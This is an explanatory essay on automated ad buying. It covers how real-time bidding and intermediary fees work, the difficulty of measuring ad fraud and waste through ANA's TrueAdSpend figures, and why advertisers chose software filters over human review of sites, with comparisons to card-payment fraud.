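# Why advertisers tolerated fraud, waste and opacity in automated ad buying

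## How software replaced people in buying ads

Programmatic advertising is the buying and selling of ad space by software. Its best-known form is real-time bidding, in which a website auctions each showing of an ad separately while the page loads. The industry calls each showing an impression and counts it when the ad arrives, whether or not anyone looks at it. Buyers and sellers quote prices per thousand impressions, or CPM ("cost per mille"). Around nine in ten dollars spent on digital display ads, the banners and boxes that surround online content, now go through software, according to PPC Land's *Real-time bidding*, a 2026 trade-press guide. That share includes automated deals at a fixed price, which involve no auction.

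Advertisers learned early that part of the money they spent on automated ad buying was wasted on fake audiences, ads that nobody could have seen, and fees that nobody could trace. Most kept buying anyway, which is odd given what the software replaced.

### Buying by hand

Before automation, a media buyer, usually at an agency, handled each ad purchase. The buyer worked out which newspapers, magazines or stations reached the people the client wanted, then negotiated with each one's sales staff, starting from the publisher's rate card. Both sides then signed an insertion order, a short contract that set out where and when the ad would run, its size and its price. Afterwards the buyer checked that the ad had run. In print, the proof was often a tear sheet, the page torn out of the issue and sent with the bill.

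Early websites sold banner ads in much the same way, and some publishers still do. *Appendix M* of the UK competition regulator's study of digital advertising describes ad space that publishers sell at a fixed price, directly to particular advertisers or agencies. Whatever its faults, this system let buyers know where an ad would appear before they agreed to pay for it.

A tear sheet proved that a newspaper had printed an ad, but not that the paper sold as many copies as its owner claimed. Ad prices rose with circulation, so owners had a reason to exaggerate. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (Gordon, Jerath and colleagues, 2020) notes that many did so fraudulently. It adds that the first newspaper advertising agent represented advertisers but took his commission from publishers, so the human buyer was not always on the client's side either.

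The industry responded to inflated circulation figures by having an independent body, the Audit Bureau of Circulation, verify publishers' audience numbers. Gordon and colleagues call this kind of remedy a partial solution, which seems fair, but it was very useful because one audit of a newspaper served every advertiser in it, without a separate count for each ad.

### One impression, from page load to payment

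Software began auctioning impressions one at a time in the late 2000s, on exchanges such as Right Media and DoubleClick's AdX, and these auctions reached substantial volume around 2010. That November, a few buying and selling platforms began developing OpenRTB, a shared protocol for the auctions, which the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the industry's standards body, later adopted. IAB's *OpenRTB 2.x* (2016) likens the auction to how financial markets operate. An auction was useful because, as PPC Land explains, impressions on the same website vary in value to the same buyer, but a rate card gives them all the same price.

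Suppose a reader opens a recipe page with one empty ad slot. The publisher sells that slot through a supply-side platform, which offers publishers' space to many buyers at once. These platforms often run the auction too, in which case they are also called exchanges. Advertisers bid through a demand-side platform, which holds their budgets and instructions and bids for them. Microsoft's *Auction overview*, the technical documentation for an exchange called Xandr, describes how the two platforms interact.

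1. The page sends the exchange an ad call. It carries the size of the slot, the address of the page and sometimes a minimum price, along with an ID for the reader and whatever the publisher has supplied about age and gender.
2. The exchange asks outside data providers what else they know about this reader. They have 10 milliseconds to answer.
3. The exchange sends all of this to the bidders as a bid request, together with the publisher's list of advertisers it won't accept.
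4. Each bidder's algorithm works out what the impression is worth and returns a price, plus the ID of an ad that the seller has already approved.
5. Once every bidder has replied, or after 150 milliseconds, the exchange picks the highest bid that comes with an approved ad. The winner generally pays what it bid. (For roughly the first decade most display auctions charged the winner about the runner-up's price instead; the market switched in 2018 and 2019.)
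6. The ad goes to the reader's browser, or else the bid goes to the publisher's own ad server, the software that makes the final choice of what to show. Each bidder then learns whether it won.

Other exchanges run at similar speeds. Google says its own round of requests and bids takes about 100 milliseconds. According to its technical guide, Google waits between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds for a bid, depending on the format and the type of auction, and discards any that arrive late.

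Nobody knows exactly how many ad auctions run each day, but any plausible total is too large for people to watch. Index Exchange's *Exchange Efficiency* reports 750 billion requests a day on that exchange alone. PubMatic's *Form 10-K*, the annual report of another exchange, reports hundreds of billions of ad impressions and a trillion bids daily. In a press release, PubMatic (2025) put its daily impressions at over 821 billion, or about a hundred for every person alive. These figures count far more than ads shown. Most of the impressions must be openings offered for sale, many of which go unsold, and a publisher can offer the same slot through several exchanges at once. An outside estimate is similar in scale. *What is Real Time Bidding?* (Geoghegan, 2025), written for a privacy group, gives 178 trillion auctions a year across the United States and Europe, or nearly 490 billion a day.

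An advertiser's money passes through several intermediaries, firms that stand between advertiser and publisher and take a share. The advertiser's agency typically charges for a broad bundle of services, often partly through a fixed fee. The demand-side platform takes a percentage of what its clients spend, as The Trade Desk, one of the largest, explains in its *Form 10-K*. Data providers charge for information about readers, and verification firms charge for checking the traffic. The supply-side platform keeps a percentage of the value of the impressions it sells, which is how PubMatic earns most of its fees. Advertisers and publishers also pay for their own ad servers. Google Ads, Google's buying tool for smaller advertisers, instead keeps the difference between what the advertiser pays and what it bids on the advertiser's behalf. Most of these firms therefore earn more when more money passes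 through, regardless of what it buys.

The sums on any one impression are minute. In the trade column *Why Programmatic Advertising Fraud Exists*, Vidakovic gives a price of $1 to $2 per thousand impressions for ordinary display ads. At $2, our recipe-page impression costs a fifth of a cent. The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK regulator, collected fee data from most of the large intermediaries for *Appendix R* (2020) and found that publishers received about 65% of what advertisers spent, leaving out some charges it couldn't see. On that average, the recipe site gets 0.13 cents and the intermediaries share the other 0.07 cents.

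Arete, a research firm, complained to the regulator that ad intermediaries' fees were high, since trading shares costs less than 1% of their value. The regulator replied that a share trade is worth at least a hundred times as much as an ad trade, so the intermediaries' fee per trade is only about a third of the cost of trading shares. Both points are right. The fees are a large proportion of an ad's price but amount to almost nothing per trade, and the same is true of any loss on a single impression.

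### Fraud, waste and opacity

Complaints about this market tend to run together, and they shouldn't, because a check that catches one problem can miss another entirely.

Ad fraud means deliberately charging for impressions, clicks or sales that are fake or misdescribed. The standard case is what Vidakovic calls non-human traffic. A program on a hijacked computer opens the recipe page with nobody sitting there. The page sends its ad call, the exchange runs the same six steps, and a bidder wins. The sequence looks the same as it would for a human visitor, but the advertiser pays to show an ad to a machine.

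Waste is money spent, without any deception, on impressions that are real but worthless. With auto-refreshing ads, for example, a recipe page might load a new ad every half minute while a real person is reading further down, and each new ad counts as an impression. Vidakovic blames pricing by the thousand impressions both for this and for articles that publishers split into multi-page slideshows so that every click loads more ads.

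Opacity is the advertiser's inability to find out where its ads ran or who kept its money. In 2020 ISBA, the British advertisers' association, and the accountants PwC tried to follow about £100 million of spending by 15 large advertisers through every intermediary to the publisher. Even with PwC's help, 15% of the money could not be attributed to anyone, as *Appendix R* recounts. It was not necessarily stolen; ISBA and PwC suggested unseen fees, resale between intermediaries, currency conversion and gaps in the data, among other explanations.

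Publishers also had to guess how much Google, the market's largest intermediary, kept from each sale. Some suspected hidden fees, so they bought ad space on their own sites through Google's tools and compared what they had paid with what they got back. In some of these tests, Google's cut came out at around 70%, though the publishers couldn't match each purchase exactly to the ad that appeared. The regulator, which had the legal power to demand Google's records of individual impressions, found an average of 30% for the same route.

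### Where a person could still look

Human review here means that a person checks a purchase or a placement and can refuse it. How far software replaced this review in ad buying depends on what the person would be checking.

Nobody can step in before an individual ad is shown, because there is only a tenth of a second to do so. Exchanges such as PubMatic give buyers a log of each impression, but people can check it only after the ad has run.

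At the next level up, the site, a person can look at a website and decide whether the ad belongs there. An advertiser can also restrict its ads to a list of approved websites, called a site list, and exchanges provide the controls to enforce such choices. But the number of sites makes this difficult, since Google alone offers space on millions of websites and apps. In the sequence that Microsoft describes, the seller must approve an ad before it can win an auction, but the buyer doesn't have to approve the page. Bidders can opt out of certain kinds of space, but they are included by default.

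Suppliers, meaning the exchanges, platforms and publishers that an advertiser buys from, are far fewer. In its report for 2024, The Trade Desk counted just over 220 with a direct connection to its platform, few enough for a person to check one by one. People do review suppliers, mostly on the seller's side. PubMatic, for example, lists manual review among its quality controls, along with fraud-detection software and a promise to credit buyers for any fraudulent space they bought. But some of PubMatic's suppliers are aggregators that bring in thousands of sites and apps from smaller publishers, so approving one supplier can let in a great many pages that nobody at the advertiser has ever seen.

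People still choose a campaign's audience, set its budget, cap how often one person sees the ad and read the reports, but they sign a different kind of contract. The Trade Desk contrasts its standing agreements, which renew automatically every year, with the older insertion orders, which covered one campaign at a time. Instead of approving each purchase, buyers now approve an ongoing relationship and a set of instructions, which software follows to make millions of purchases.

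An advertiser unhappy with automated buying could have acted without inspecting every impression. It could have put someone in charge of a list of sites, or cut its suppliers to a number that one employee could know well. It could also have followed the example of print, where the industry dealt with false numbers by auditing publications instead of ads.

Buyers had been warned about the fraud and the fees. Trade columnists were explaining the fraud and the reasons for it, and the American advertisers' association published a study of the fees in 2017. In a 2019 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite, 69% of agency professionals named ad fraud as the leading threat to digital ad budgets. Buyers could also leave easily, at least at The Trade Desk, the biggest independent buying platform. Its clients commit to no material amount of spending and can leave on 60 days' notice, yet the company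 reports keeping more than 95% of them in each of eleven straight years. Some of those clients surely did tighten their lists and question their suppliers. But after years of hearing complaints, most buyers added another layer of software to filter the traffic instead of bringing people back.

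## How much money was lost, and how anyone knows

The best available measure of what automated ad buying delivers is TrueAdSpend, which the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), the trade body for US advertisers, updates every quarter. It is the share of spending that pays for ads that software could measure, appeared on a screen and showed no sign of fake traffic. It does not count ads on made-for-advertising sites, which are built to carry as many ads as possible. ANA (2026) put the share at 45.1% for the second quarter of 2026, up from 43.3% in the first quarter, 37% in mid-2025 and 36% in 2023.

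The rise has been bumpy, as the figures in ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) and its other editions show. All are percentages of spending.

| Period | Platform fees | Ads that did not qualify | TrueAdSpend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 29.0 | 35.0 | 36.0 |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 26.3 | 43.9 |
| Q1 2025 | 26.1 | 32.9 | 41.0 |
| Q2 2025 | 25.2 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Q3 2025 | 23.8 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
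| Q4 2025 | 23.7 | 40.1 | 36.3 |
| Q1 2026 | 25.9 | 30.8 | 43.3 |
| Q2 2026 | 27.2 | 27.7 | 45.1 |

### How the measure is built

The calculation uses the logs that each company keeps of individual impressions. The advertiser's demand-side platform records the price paid for an impression and where the money went. A verification firm records whether the ad came into view and whether the visitor looked human. The company Fiducia matches the two logs using an ID attached to each impression, and the calculation covers only impressions that appear in both.

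Fiducia then subtracts. Platform fees come off first, followed by the money spent on each kind of unsatisfactory impression. No impression counts twice: if a bot loads an ad that is also out of view, for example, the cost goes under invalid traffic and nowhere else. (Invalid traffic is activity that doesn't seem to come from a real, interested person.)

Suppose an advertiser put $100 into its buying platform in the second quarter of 2026. On ANA's averages, $27.20 went on fees to the platforms and data providers, $10.10 on ads that never properly came into view, and 10 cents on invalid traffic. By subtraction, another $17.50 went on made-for-advertising sites and ads that the verification software couldn't assess. Nearly all of that must have gone on the ads that couldn't be assessed, since made-for-advertising sites took only about 1% of spending in the previous quarter, down from 15% in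 2023. The remaining $45.10 is TrueAdSpend.

The $100 is what reaches the buying platform after the agency takes its fee. *Explaining working media* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ANA's 2017 study found agencies took about 6 cents of each dollar. If that still holds, an advertiser's 45 cents falls to about 42 once the fee is counted.

Even ANA's own reports use the term TrueAdSpend loosely. The third-quarter edition of ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2025) gives it as 39.0% and, a few pages later, as 68.8%, adding that nearly seven in ten ad dollars reach "working media". The second figure is for the median advertiser, but the main difference appears to be that it leaves out all fees, since it equals 100% minus the median loss to poor-quality ads.

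### Why the other 55 cents are not all fraud

Most of the remaining 54.9% plainly wasn't stolen. Some of it went to fees, which pay for services, and an advertiser may overpay for those without being deceived. Some was wasted on ads like the one at the bottom of our recipe page, which the reader never scrolled down to.

The unmeasurable ads are harder to classify because nobody knows what happened to them. Some ran unseen, some may have been fake, and others were watched by whole families. In an August briefing on connected TV, which is television delivered over the internet, ANA (2026) reported that measured viewability on identical ad supply ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the instrumentation.

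ANA's TrueAdSpend index fell by nearly three points in the first quarter of 2025, mainly because ANA began fully including connected TV ads, which are hard to measure. The share of spending on unmeasurable ads rose from 13.6% to 17.4%. Without television, it would have dropped to 8.5%, according to the first-quarter edition of ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2025).

The 45.1% in 2026, which ANA calls a record, is a record only for the series that includes television. The figure for web and mobile alone had already reached 47.1% in the third quarter of 2025. The web and mobile figure is also fairer to compare with the 36% of 2023, because the original study left television out.

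Dollar totals are easy to misread in the same way. ANA (2025) announced its mid-2025 results under a headline about $26.8 billion in "wasted" spending. That number seems to be 25.8% of a $104 billion world market, and the 25.8% comes from a simulation of what advertisers could gain by moving a third of their spending from worse impressions to better ones. The $26.8 billion is therefore an estimate of possible improvement, not a count of stolen money, and it is scaled up to the whole world from $146 million of actual purchases.

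TrueAdSpend can also overstate how much money was well spent. TAG, an industry body that works with ANA on the benchmark, found that "AI slop", mass-produced content made to earn ad revenue, received between 1.3% and 2.4% of open-web programmatic spending in early 2026. These pages often score well on viewability and show little invalid traffic, so an ad on one of them can qualify as a good impression. An ad shown to a bot can also qualify if the verification software fails to detect the bot. The true share of money well spent could therefore be higher or lower than 45.1%.

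### Who volunteers to be measured

All the advertisers in these figures volunteered, as the law firm Katten pointed out about the 2023 study. That study included 21 advertisers and 12 companies from the supply chain. By early 2026, 86 advertisers had signed up and 66 were supplying data, covering $160 million of spending in the quarter.

The other 20 show that an advertiser's willingness isn't enough, because its suppliers also have to release the logs it asks for. The problem was worse in 2017, when only seven of 58 interested advertisers could take part fully in ANA's study of fees. Rijo explains that many of the rest had no contractual right to data about their own purchases.

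Companies that volunteer this data are probably more careful than average, so the market as a whole probably does worse than 45%. Even among the volunteers, the better-performing half got 52.3% and the other half 31.1%. The number of advertisers supplying data nearly doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, while TrueAdSpend rose seven points, so some of that rise may be due to who joined.

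Fiducia also has a commercial interest in showing a large gap that looks easy to close. It sells licences that let advertisers use the same data to improve their buying, and it advertises gains of well over 20%. I see no sign that this interest distorts the arithmetic.

### From one in a thousand to one in five

Detected fraud should be counted as invalid traffic, which took 0.1% of spending in ANA's latest figures. Companies that sell fraud detection report much higher rates. The first rate in the table below comes from Spider Labs' *Spider AF Report Reveals $25.3B Global First Half Ad Fraud Losses* (2026). Mawson (2026) collected the others in *SA advertisers lose up to R12bn a year to ad fraud*, an article for a South African technology news site.

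| Firm | What it reported | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
| Spider Labs | 5.58% fraud rate, first half of 2026 | Ad fraud protection |
| Integral Ad Science | 10.9% in campaigns without fraud protection, 0.7% in those with it | Ad verification and fraud protection |
| Fraud Blocker | $84 billion of a $700 billion market, or 12% | Fraud-blocking software |
| Fraudlogix | 20.64% of 105.7 billion impressions in 2025 | Fraud and bot detection |
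| TruthsetsOnline | 41% of 6.6 million impressions in one campaign | Forensic analysis of ad campaigns |

The gap between the estimates may partly reflect real differences between the campaigns measured. Fiducia can't match an advertiser's impressions without a verification firm's log, so everyone in ANA's sample already pays for some checking. Their rate should therefore be closer to that of Integral Ad Science's protected campaigns (0.7%) than its unprotected ones (10.9%), and at 0.1% it is, though Integral Ad Science benefits from showing that contrast. Averages also hide advertisers with much larger losses. In early 2025, the share of spending lost to invalid traffic ranged from 0.02% to 11.8% among ANA participants.

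The firms also count different things. Fraudlogix measures invalid traffic, which includes automated visits not meant to deceive anyone. TruthsetsOnline calls an impression "confirmed fraudulent" if it has at least three suspicious indicators. In the campaign above, it confirmed only 12% of impressions as legitimate, and another 47% were confirmed as neither legitimate nor fraudulent. Its co-founder, Marc Dhalluin, said he couldn't call his results representative of the industry.

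Turning fraud rates into money adds more guesswork. Fraudlogix, with a rate of about one in five, puts $37 billion of spending at risk each year. Spider Labs has a rate barely a quarter as high, yet it arrives at $25.3 billion for six months alone, so the two must be applying their rates to markets of very different sizes. The R12 billion that Mawson's headline calls fraud is the top of a range that starts at R2.8 billion. That range matches what you get by multiplying the estimated size of the South African market by the 20% to 60% that TruthsetsOnline found in local campaigns, which it described as "wastage" rather than fraud.

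Earlier estimates were no clearer. In their 2020 academic review, Gordon and colleagues reported that most industry estimates put fraud at 10% to 30% of digital advertising revenue. The evidence they list also mixes different measures: 28% of website traffic showed strong signs of being non-human, 10% to 15% of automated desktop advertising was judged invalid, and just under 60% of clicks were confirmed as human. Shares of visits and clicks can't be averaged to find the share of money lost.

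### Why nobody can count fraud

A common definition of fraud would help, but it wouldn't be enough to measure the losses, because fraud depends on intent and an impression log doesn't record intent. A log may show that a page loaded at 3 a.m. from a data centre with no mouse movement, but the same entry could come from a harmless indexing program or a criminal's bot.

So a detector has to guess from indirect signs, and it can make two kinds of mistake. It can flag real people as fake, or it can let fakes through. If *f* is the true share of fakes, *s* the share of fakes that the detector catches and *p* the share of real impressions that it wrongly flags, then the rate it reports is

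reported rate = *s* × *f* + *p* × (1 − *f*)

If a detector flags 10% of ad impressions as fake, you can't work out the true share without knowing what percentage of fakes it catches and what percentage of real impressions it wrongly flags. In a hypothetical case where it catches only 40% of the fakes and never flags a real impression, the true share is 25%. If it instead catches every fake but also flags 8% of real impressions, the true share is about 2%.

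Gordon and colleagues suggest that researchers buy bot traffic, which is cheap, and watch what happens. Mawson found more than 2,200 website-traffic services on the freelance marketplace Fiverr, some offering thousands of visitors for as little as $5. Running known bots past a detector would show how many it catches, but only for the kind of bot that anyone can buy cheaply.

More sophisticated ad fraud is designed to evade detection. Once a network detects fraud, it can reverse the charges and expel the culprit, so the fraudsters who stay in business are those who avoid being caught. Gordon and colleagues define competent ad fraud as fraud that is sufficiently unlikely to be detected. The operation known as 3ve, whose discovery in 2018 led to the first criminal charges for ad fraud, used more than 1.7 million infected computers. A second ring, charged in the same indictment, allegedly programmed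 data-centre servers to scroll down pages with a fake mouse, stop videos partway through and appear to be logged in to Facebook. Until investigators found the two rings, many firms may well have counted traffic like this as human.

Outsiders can't easily check detection firms' work either, since publishing a detection method would help fraudsters evade it. Advertisers have to trust numbers from companies with a stake in them. Gordon and colleagues point out that a detection firm may over-report fraud to attract business, while a company that sells ads may under-report it to reassure clients. Sellers' figures can be just as hard to interpret. Facebook said that it "took action on" 6.6 billion fake accounts in the year to September 2019, without specifying the action or precisely defining a fake account.

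Two publishers could check claims about their ad space against their own records, so I find their results more convincing than any of the industry-wide percentages. The *Financial Times* did not sell ad space in programmatic marketplaces, so all the FT.com space it found for sale in 25 exchanges was fake. The fake video space came to 30 times what the site really had. *The Guardian* bought video ads that intermediaries were offering as space on its website, and 72% of them had never run there. But each case covers only one publisher, and both involve the same type of fraud, which the industry has since made harder by having publishers list their authorised sellers.

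Nobody holds such records for the market as a whole. The advertisers who volunteered for ANA's studies were unusually attentive, yet in 2023 they spent 35 cents of each dollar on ads that were unseen, unmeasurable or otherwise substandard. In the best quarter so far, the figure was almost 28 cents. Neither figure includes fraud that the software missed. Advertisers could read about these large, persistent losses in their own association's reports, but neither they nor anyone else has ever been able to count precisely how much of the money was stolen.

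## What it costs to check one ad

An advertiser doesn't need an exact count of fraud to decide whether a person should check its ads. It needs a rough idea of how often something goes wrong and what a check would cost. Checking pays when

chance of a fault × loss from the fault × chance that the reviewer catches it > cost of the check

The left side is what a check saves on average. Suppose one invoice in fifty is wrong by its full amount of $10,000, and a careful reading catches half of these errors. Reading an invoice then saves 0.02 × $10,000 × 0.5, or $100, on average, so half an hour's reading is easily worth it. The rule assumes that the reviewer can still refuse to pay or get the money back.

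### One impression

At a CPM of $5 (the price per thousand impressions), showing an ad once costs half a cent. One second of work by a reviewer earning $18 an hour costs the same. If 20% of ads are fake and the reviewer never makes a mistake, a check saves a tenth of a cent on average, which pays for a fifth of a second of the reviewer's time.

These assumptions give the reviewer more time than typical wages and prices would. *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, puts the median American wage in May 2025 at $24.51 an hour. The median for office and administrative staff was $47,450 a year, or about $22.80 an hour. The assumed price is also on the high side. WARC, a marketing research service, reports that programmatic display ads averaged $4.80 per thousand impressions in ANA's 2017 study, and ANA found an open-market price of $3.58 in early 2026.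 In ANA's 2023 study, half of the impressions cost less than $3 per thousand, according to the law firm Reed Smith. At the open-market price and an office worker's wage, the reviewer would have just over a tenth of a second instead of a fifth.

The 20% is also near the top of the plausible range. George Mason University's *Online ad fraud is a feature, not a bug*, an article about its own researchers' work, puts fraud at "upwards of 20 percent" of global ad spending without giving a source. At the 0.1% of spending that ANA recorded as invalid traffic in mid-2026, the perfect reviewer would have one millisecond to check each ad.

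Even at 20%, a ten-second check would pay for itself only if each impression cost at least 25 cents, or a CPM of $250. No plausible improvement in training or office software would make checking cheap enough to be worthwhile.

A person could check a random sample instead. Looking at 1,000 impressions out of a million for ten seconds each takes under three hours and costs $50, and the result applies to the whole $5,000 purchase. If 20% of the impressions were faulty, the sample would normally give an estimate within about 2.5 percentage points of that figure. Sampling makes checking affordable even though each impression costs only half a cent, but the reviewer still has to recognise a fake, and a convincing bot's log entry looks like a person's. A sample of pages would be more useful, since a person can see when a page is mostly ads.

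### What buying by hand cost

People never checked individual impressions under the old system either. They placed orders, and the paperwork was expensive. Bionic's *Digital Media Planning Workflow Cost Calculator* estimates that an agency needs 482.5 hours of work, costing $40,356, to spend $500,000 of a client's money on guaranteed ads at ten websites, with ten placements on each. That works out to about 48 hours and $4,035 per site. The total is 8% of the budget, and agency executives told Bionic that 10% to 12% was more typical.

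Bionic sells media-planning software and says it commissioned the research to understand the problem it wanted to solve. Its figure of 8% is still much lower than the one the industry had been using. Google and others often repeated that administration accounted for 28% of the cost of web advertising, compared with 2% in television. Digiday's *Digital Ad Buying Has a People Problem* traces the 28% to ThinkEquity, an investment research firm, and treats the 8% as fairly good news.

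Bionic found that 64% of those hours went on implementation, execution and reporting rather than judging websites, and much of that time was spent copying data from one system to another. For publishers, a typical campaign took two salespeople five hours, someone to set up the ads two hours and a billing clerk one hour, according to Think with Google, Google's marketing site.

Rosenzweig, Nguyen and colleagues studied the same process in 2018 for Boston Consulting Group, in work that Google commissioned. They found staff retyping orders from scanned documents and taking screenshots, the modern equivalent of tear sheets, to prove that ads had run. One agency mocked up its screenshots because that was quicker than taking real ones. Some firms tolerated small losses even in this manual process, ignoring any discrepancy of less than 10% between the agency's records and the publisher's.

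At a CPM of $5, the $50,000 that Bionic's imaginary client spends on each site would buy ten million impressions. The 48 hours of labour for each order come to less than a fiftieth of a second per impression. Ordering by hand was affordable only because one order covered so many ads, so it was limited to fairly large sites. At $4,035 per site, ordering from 12,000 sites would cost over $48 million.

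Software solved this problem, but open auctions also took the choice of site away from people, which wasn't necessary. Under "programmatic guaranteed", an advertiser agrees a fixed price with a publisher it has chosen, and software handles the rest. Rosenzweig and colleagues found that this took publishers 57% less time than manual orders and agencies 29% less, not counting the initial request for proposals. Google had an interest in that result, and the sample was only 12 agencies and 10 publishers. Still, the arrangement shows that software can take over the expensive clerical work while a person decides whether a particular website is a sensible place for the ad.

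### Twelve thousand sites

Bringing back only a person's decision about where an ad runs would cost 60 cents a site, assuming each site takes two minutes to check and the checker earns $18 an hour. At that rate, checking 12,000 sites, roughly the number JPMorgan Chase once checked by hand, would take one person 400 hours, or ten weeks, and cost $7,200.

If the advertiser spreads $1 million evenly across the list, each site gets about $83. If one site in ten is worthless and the reviewer spots only half of those, a check saves an average of 0.1 × $83 × 0.5, or a little over $4, which is about seven times its cost. Checking the whole list costs $7,200 and keeps $50,000 away from worthless sites. This reviewer is much less reliable than the perfect one who had a fifth of a second, but each decision covers more than 16,000 ads.

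On the same assumptions, checking all of those 12,000 sites breaks even only if an advertiser spends at least $144,000 across them. A shop with a budget of $20,000 would do better to pick a few dozen sites, or to share the cost of a list with other shops.

ANA's participants were far above that threshold. In the 2023 study, as ANA later summarised it, 21 advertisers spent $123 million over about five months, or nearly $6 million each. The median advertiser's ads ran on 44,000 websites. Reviewing each site for two minutes would have cost about $26,400. Made-for-advertising sites took 15% of spending that year, or almost $880,000 per advertiser. Too many ads on a page is one of the easier faults for a person to recognise. A reviewer who identified the sites receiving half of that money would have redirected about $440,000.

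This calculation is rough because it combines an average budget with a median number of sites, and because some ads on made-for-advertising sites do reach real people. But the money redirected is more than 16 times the cost of the review. Even if those ads were worth half of what the advertisers paid for them, the waste avoided would be more than eight times the cost of the review.

Checking is cheaper still because a small share of the sites carries most of the ads. In early 2025 the median advertiser in ANA's sample used 53,799 websites and apps, but the top 3,000 carried 90.3% of all impressions. At two minutes each, one person could check 3,000 in 100 hours, for $1,800. If one site in ten is worthless and a reviewer spots half of those, a check costs more than it saves on any site that receives less than $12 of the advertiser's money. The advertiser could leave such sites off its list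 unchecked. It would lose some real readers on small, decent websites, though it could reach many of the same people elsewhere.

More recent figures are consistent with this. In the first quarter of 2026, the better-performing half of ANA's advertisers used 32,998 websites and apps, while the other half used 67,049. The better-performing half also lost much less to ads that were out of view or couldn't be measured. ANA sorted the advertisers by their results, so the comparison can't show that shorter lists caused the better results. Careful advertisers may keep short lists and also do other things well.

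Site-level review has limits. Sites change, so somebody has to repeat the work, although reviewing all 12,000 four times a year would cost only $28,800. Apps and television channels take longer to inspect than web pages. A reviewer also can't see which of a good website's visitors are bots, or whether a seller offering its ad space has the right to sell it. The *Financial Times* would pass any inspection, but all the FT.com space on those 25 exchanges was fake. Human review is therefore a much better defence against waste than against fraud.

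Each ad involves so little money that it's easy to see why nobody checks individual impressions, but that doesn't explain why large advertisers left tens of thousands of sites unchecked when checking them would have cost a fraction of one percent of what they were spending.

### Why buyers chose filters

Unlike people, software filters can judge an impression before the auction closes. A filter costs money to build but almost nothing each time it runs.

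In an invented example, an advertiser buys a million impressions at a CPM of $5, and 100,000 of them are fake. A filter that catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly blocks 2% of the real impressions would stop 80,000 fakes, miss 20,000 and block 18,000 real impressions. If the filter costs 5 cents per thousand impressions, the advertiser pays $50 to avoid spending $400 on bots. Having a person check each impression for one second would take 278 hours and cost $5,000, as much as the ads themselves.

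The filter's mistakes cost publishers a total of $90 in legitimate sales. The advertiser loses little, because it doesn't pay for the 18,000 real impressions that were wrongly blocked and can usually buy others. Filters appeal to buyers partly because buyers get most of the benefit and bear only some of the cost.

Suppose the advertiser uses a stricter filter that catches 95% of the fakes but blocks 10% of the real impressions. It lets through 5,000 fakes instead of 20,000, but blocks 90,000 real impressions instead of 18,000. For each extra fake it stops, it blocks nearly five more real impressions. Min Chen and Abhishek Ray of George Mason University, with Subodha Kumar of Temple University, built a game-theoretic model of advertisers, publishers and the ad network between them. They argue that tougher detection always brings more false alarms, however good the technology gets. In their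 model, a network that filters more strictly may also need to pay publishers more to keep the trustworthy ones from leaving.

The trade-off also gets worse as fraud becomes rarer. If only 10,000 of the million impressions are fake, the original filter stops 8,000 fakes and blocks 19,800 real impressions. Its error rates are the same as before, but most of what it blocks is now real. An advertiser therefore can't tell from a large number of blocked impressions alone whether it had a serious fraud problem.

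The 20,000 fakes that got through in the first example, a fifth of all the fakes, are the ones that look most human. The filter removes cruder ones, such as a program that clicks on hundreds of ads a minute from one address. About 2.2% of the impressions left after filtering are fake, but the filter has classed them all as real. Unless the advertiser has another way of checking, its report will show no fraud among them.

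The security researcher Bruce Schneier, in *Click Fraud and the Problem of Authenticating People* (2006), called click fraud a classic arms race. Google improved its detection, and fraudsters responded by faking their internet addresses or taking over other people's computers. He expected the problem to get worse as computers got better at imitating people. His preferred remedy was for advertisers to stop paying for clicks and pay only when a customer buys something or completes some other action. Under the review rule, this replaces a half-cent purchase with one large enough to be worth checking. Schneier conceded that this was hard to do, because the company showing the ad becomes something like a partner in the sale.

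Filters also appealed to buyers under pressure because they required little change. An advertiser could keep its suppliers, its instructions and its enormous number of sites, and pay one more fee. Buying a filter was a sensible way to check impressions, but a filter that tests whether visitors are human does nothing about worthless pages with human visitors.

### When fraud is cheaper to bear than to prevent

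An advertiser shouldn't aim for zero fraud, because stopping the last fakes means blocking so many real impressions. The payments industry has long understood this. In *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, Patrick McKenzie argues that a fraud target of zero would be as silly as a marketing budget of zero. A company could reach it by never trusting anyone, but then it would have no customers.

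Every check on a card payment also annoys honest buyers. Asking for a billing address helps expose a stolen card number, but each extra box on a checkout form makes some people give up. The seller should therefore stop adding checks when the next one would cost more in lost sales than it would save in fraud. That point depends on the profit margin. McKenzie observes that a streaming service can accept a lot of fraud because it loses little when a thief watches a film. A shop selling games consoles has to be stricter, and might hold every first order until its fraud department has spoken to the customer.

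The review rule gives the same answer for the consoles. If a console costs $500 and one order in a hundred is fraudulent, a reviewer who makes no mistakes and earns $18 an hour can spend more than 16 minutes on each order before the review costs more than the fraud it prevents. The fraud rate is a twentieth of the 20% assumed for ads, but a console costs 100,000 times as much as an ad.

The card industry tolerates some fraud. Large issuers of US debit and prepaid cards reported fraud losses of $17.63 per $10,000 of purchases in 2023, or just under 0.18%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*. That was more than double the 2011 rate. The average purchase made without the card present, such as an online order, was $63.96. At the overall fraud rate, the expected loss on that purchase would be about 11 cents, enough to pay for about 22 seconds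 of work by a reviewer who never made a mistake.

Whether ads look better or worse than cards depends on which fraud rate you believe. The ANA's 0.1% works out to $10 per $10,000, which is lower than the debit card figure. The 20% rate works out to $2,000, more than a hundred times the debit card figure. An advertiser who says that some fraud is a cost of doing business could be describing either situation.

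There are other problems with the comparison. An argument that the best level of fraud is above zero doesn't show that the current level is the best one. Europe's experience with cards is a good example. Since 2020 the law there has required stronger proof of identity for many electronic payments, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. EBA (2025), the European Banking Authority, reported jointly with the European Central Bank that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require these checks. Payments abroad probably differ in other ways too, but a gap that large suggests that card companies had not already found the ideal level by themselves. (Fraudsters adapted here as well. More of them now trick customers into approving the payments themselves, which gets past a check designed to confirm that the customer is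 present.)

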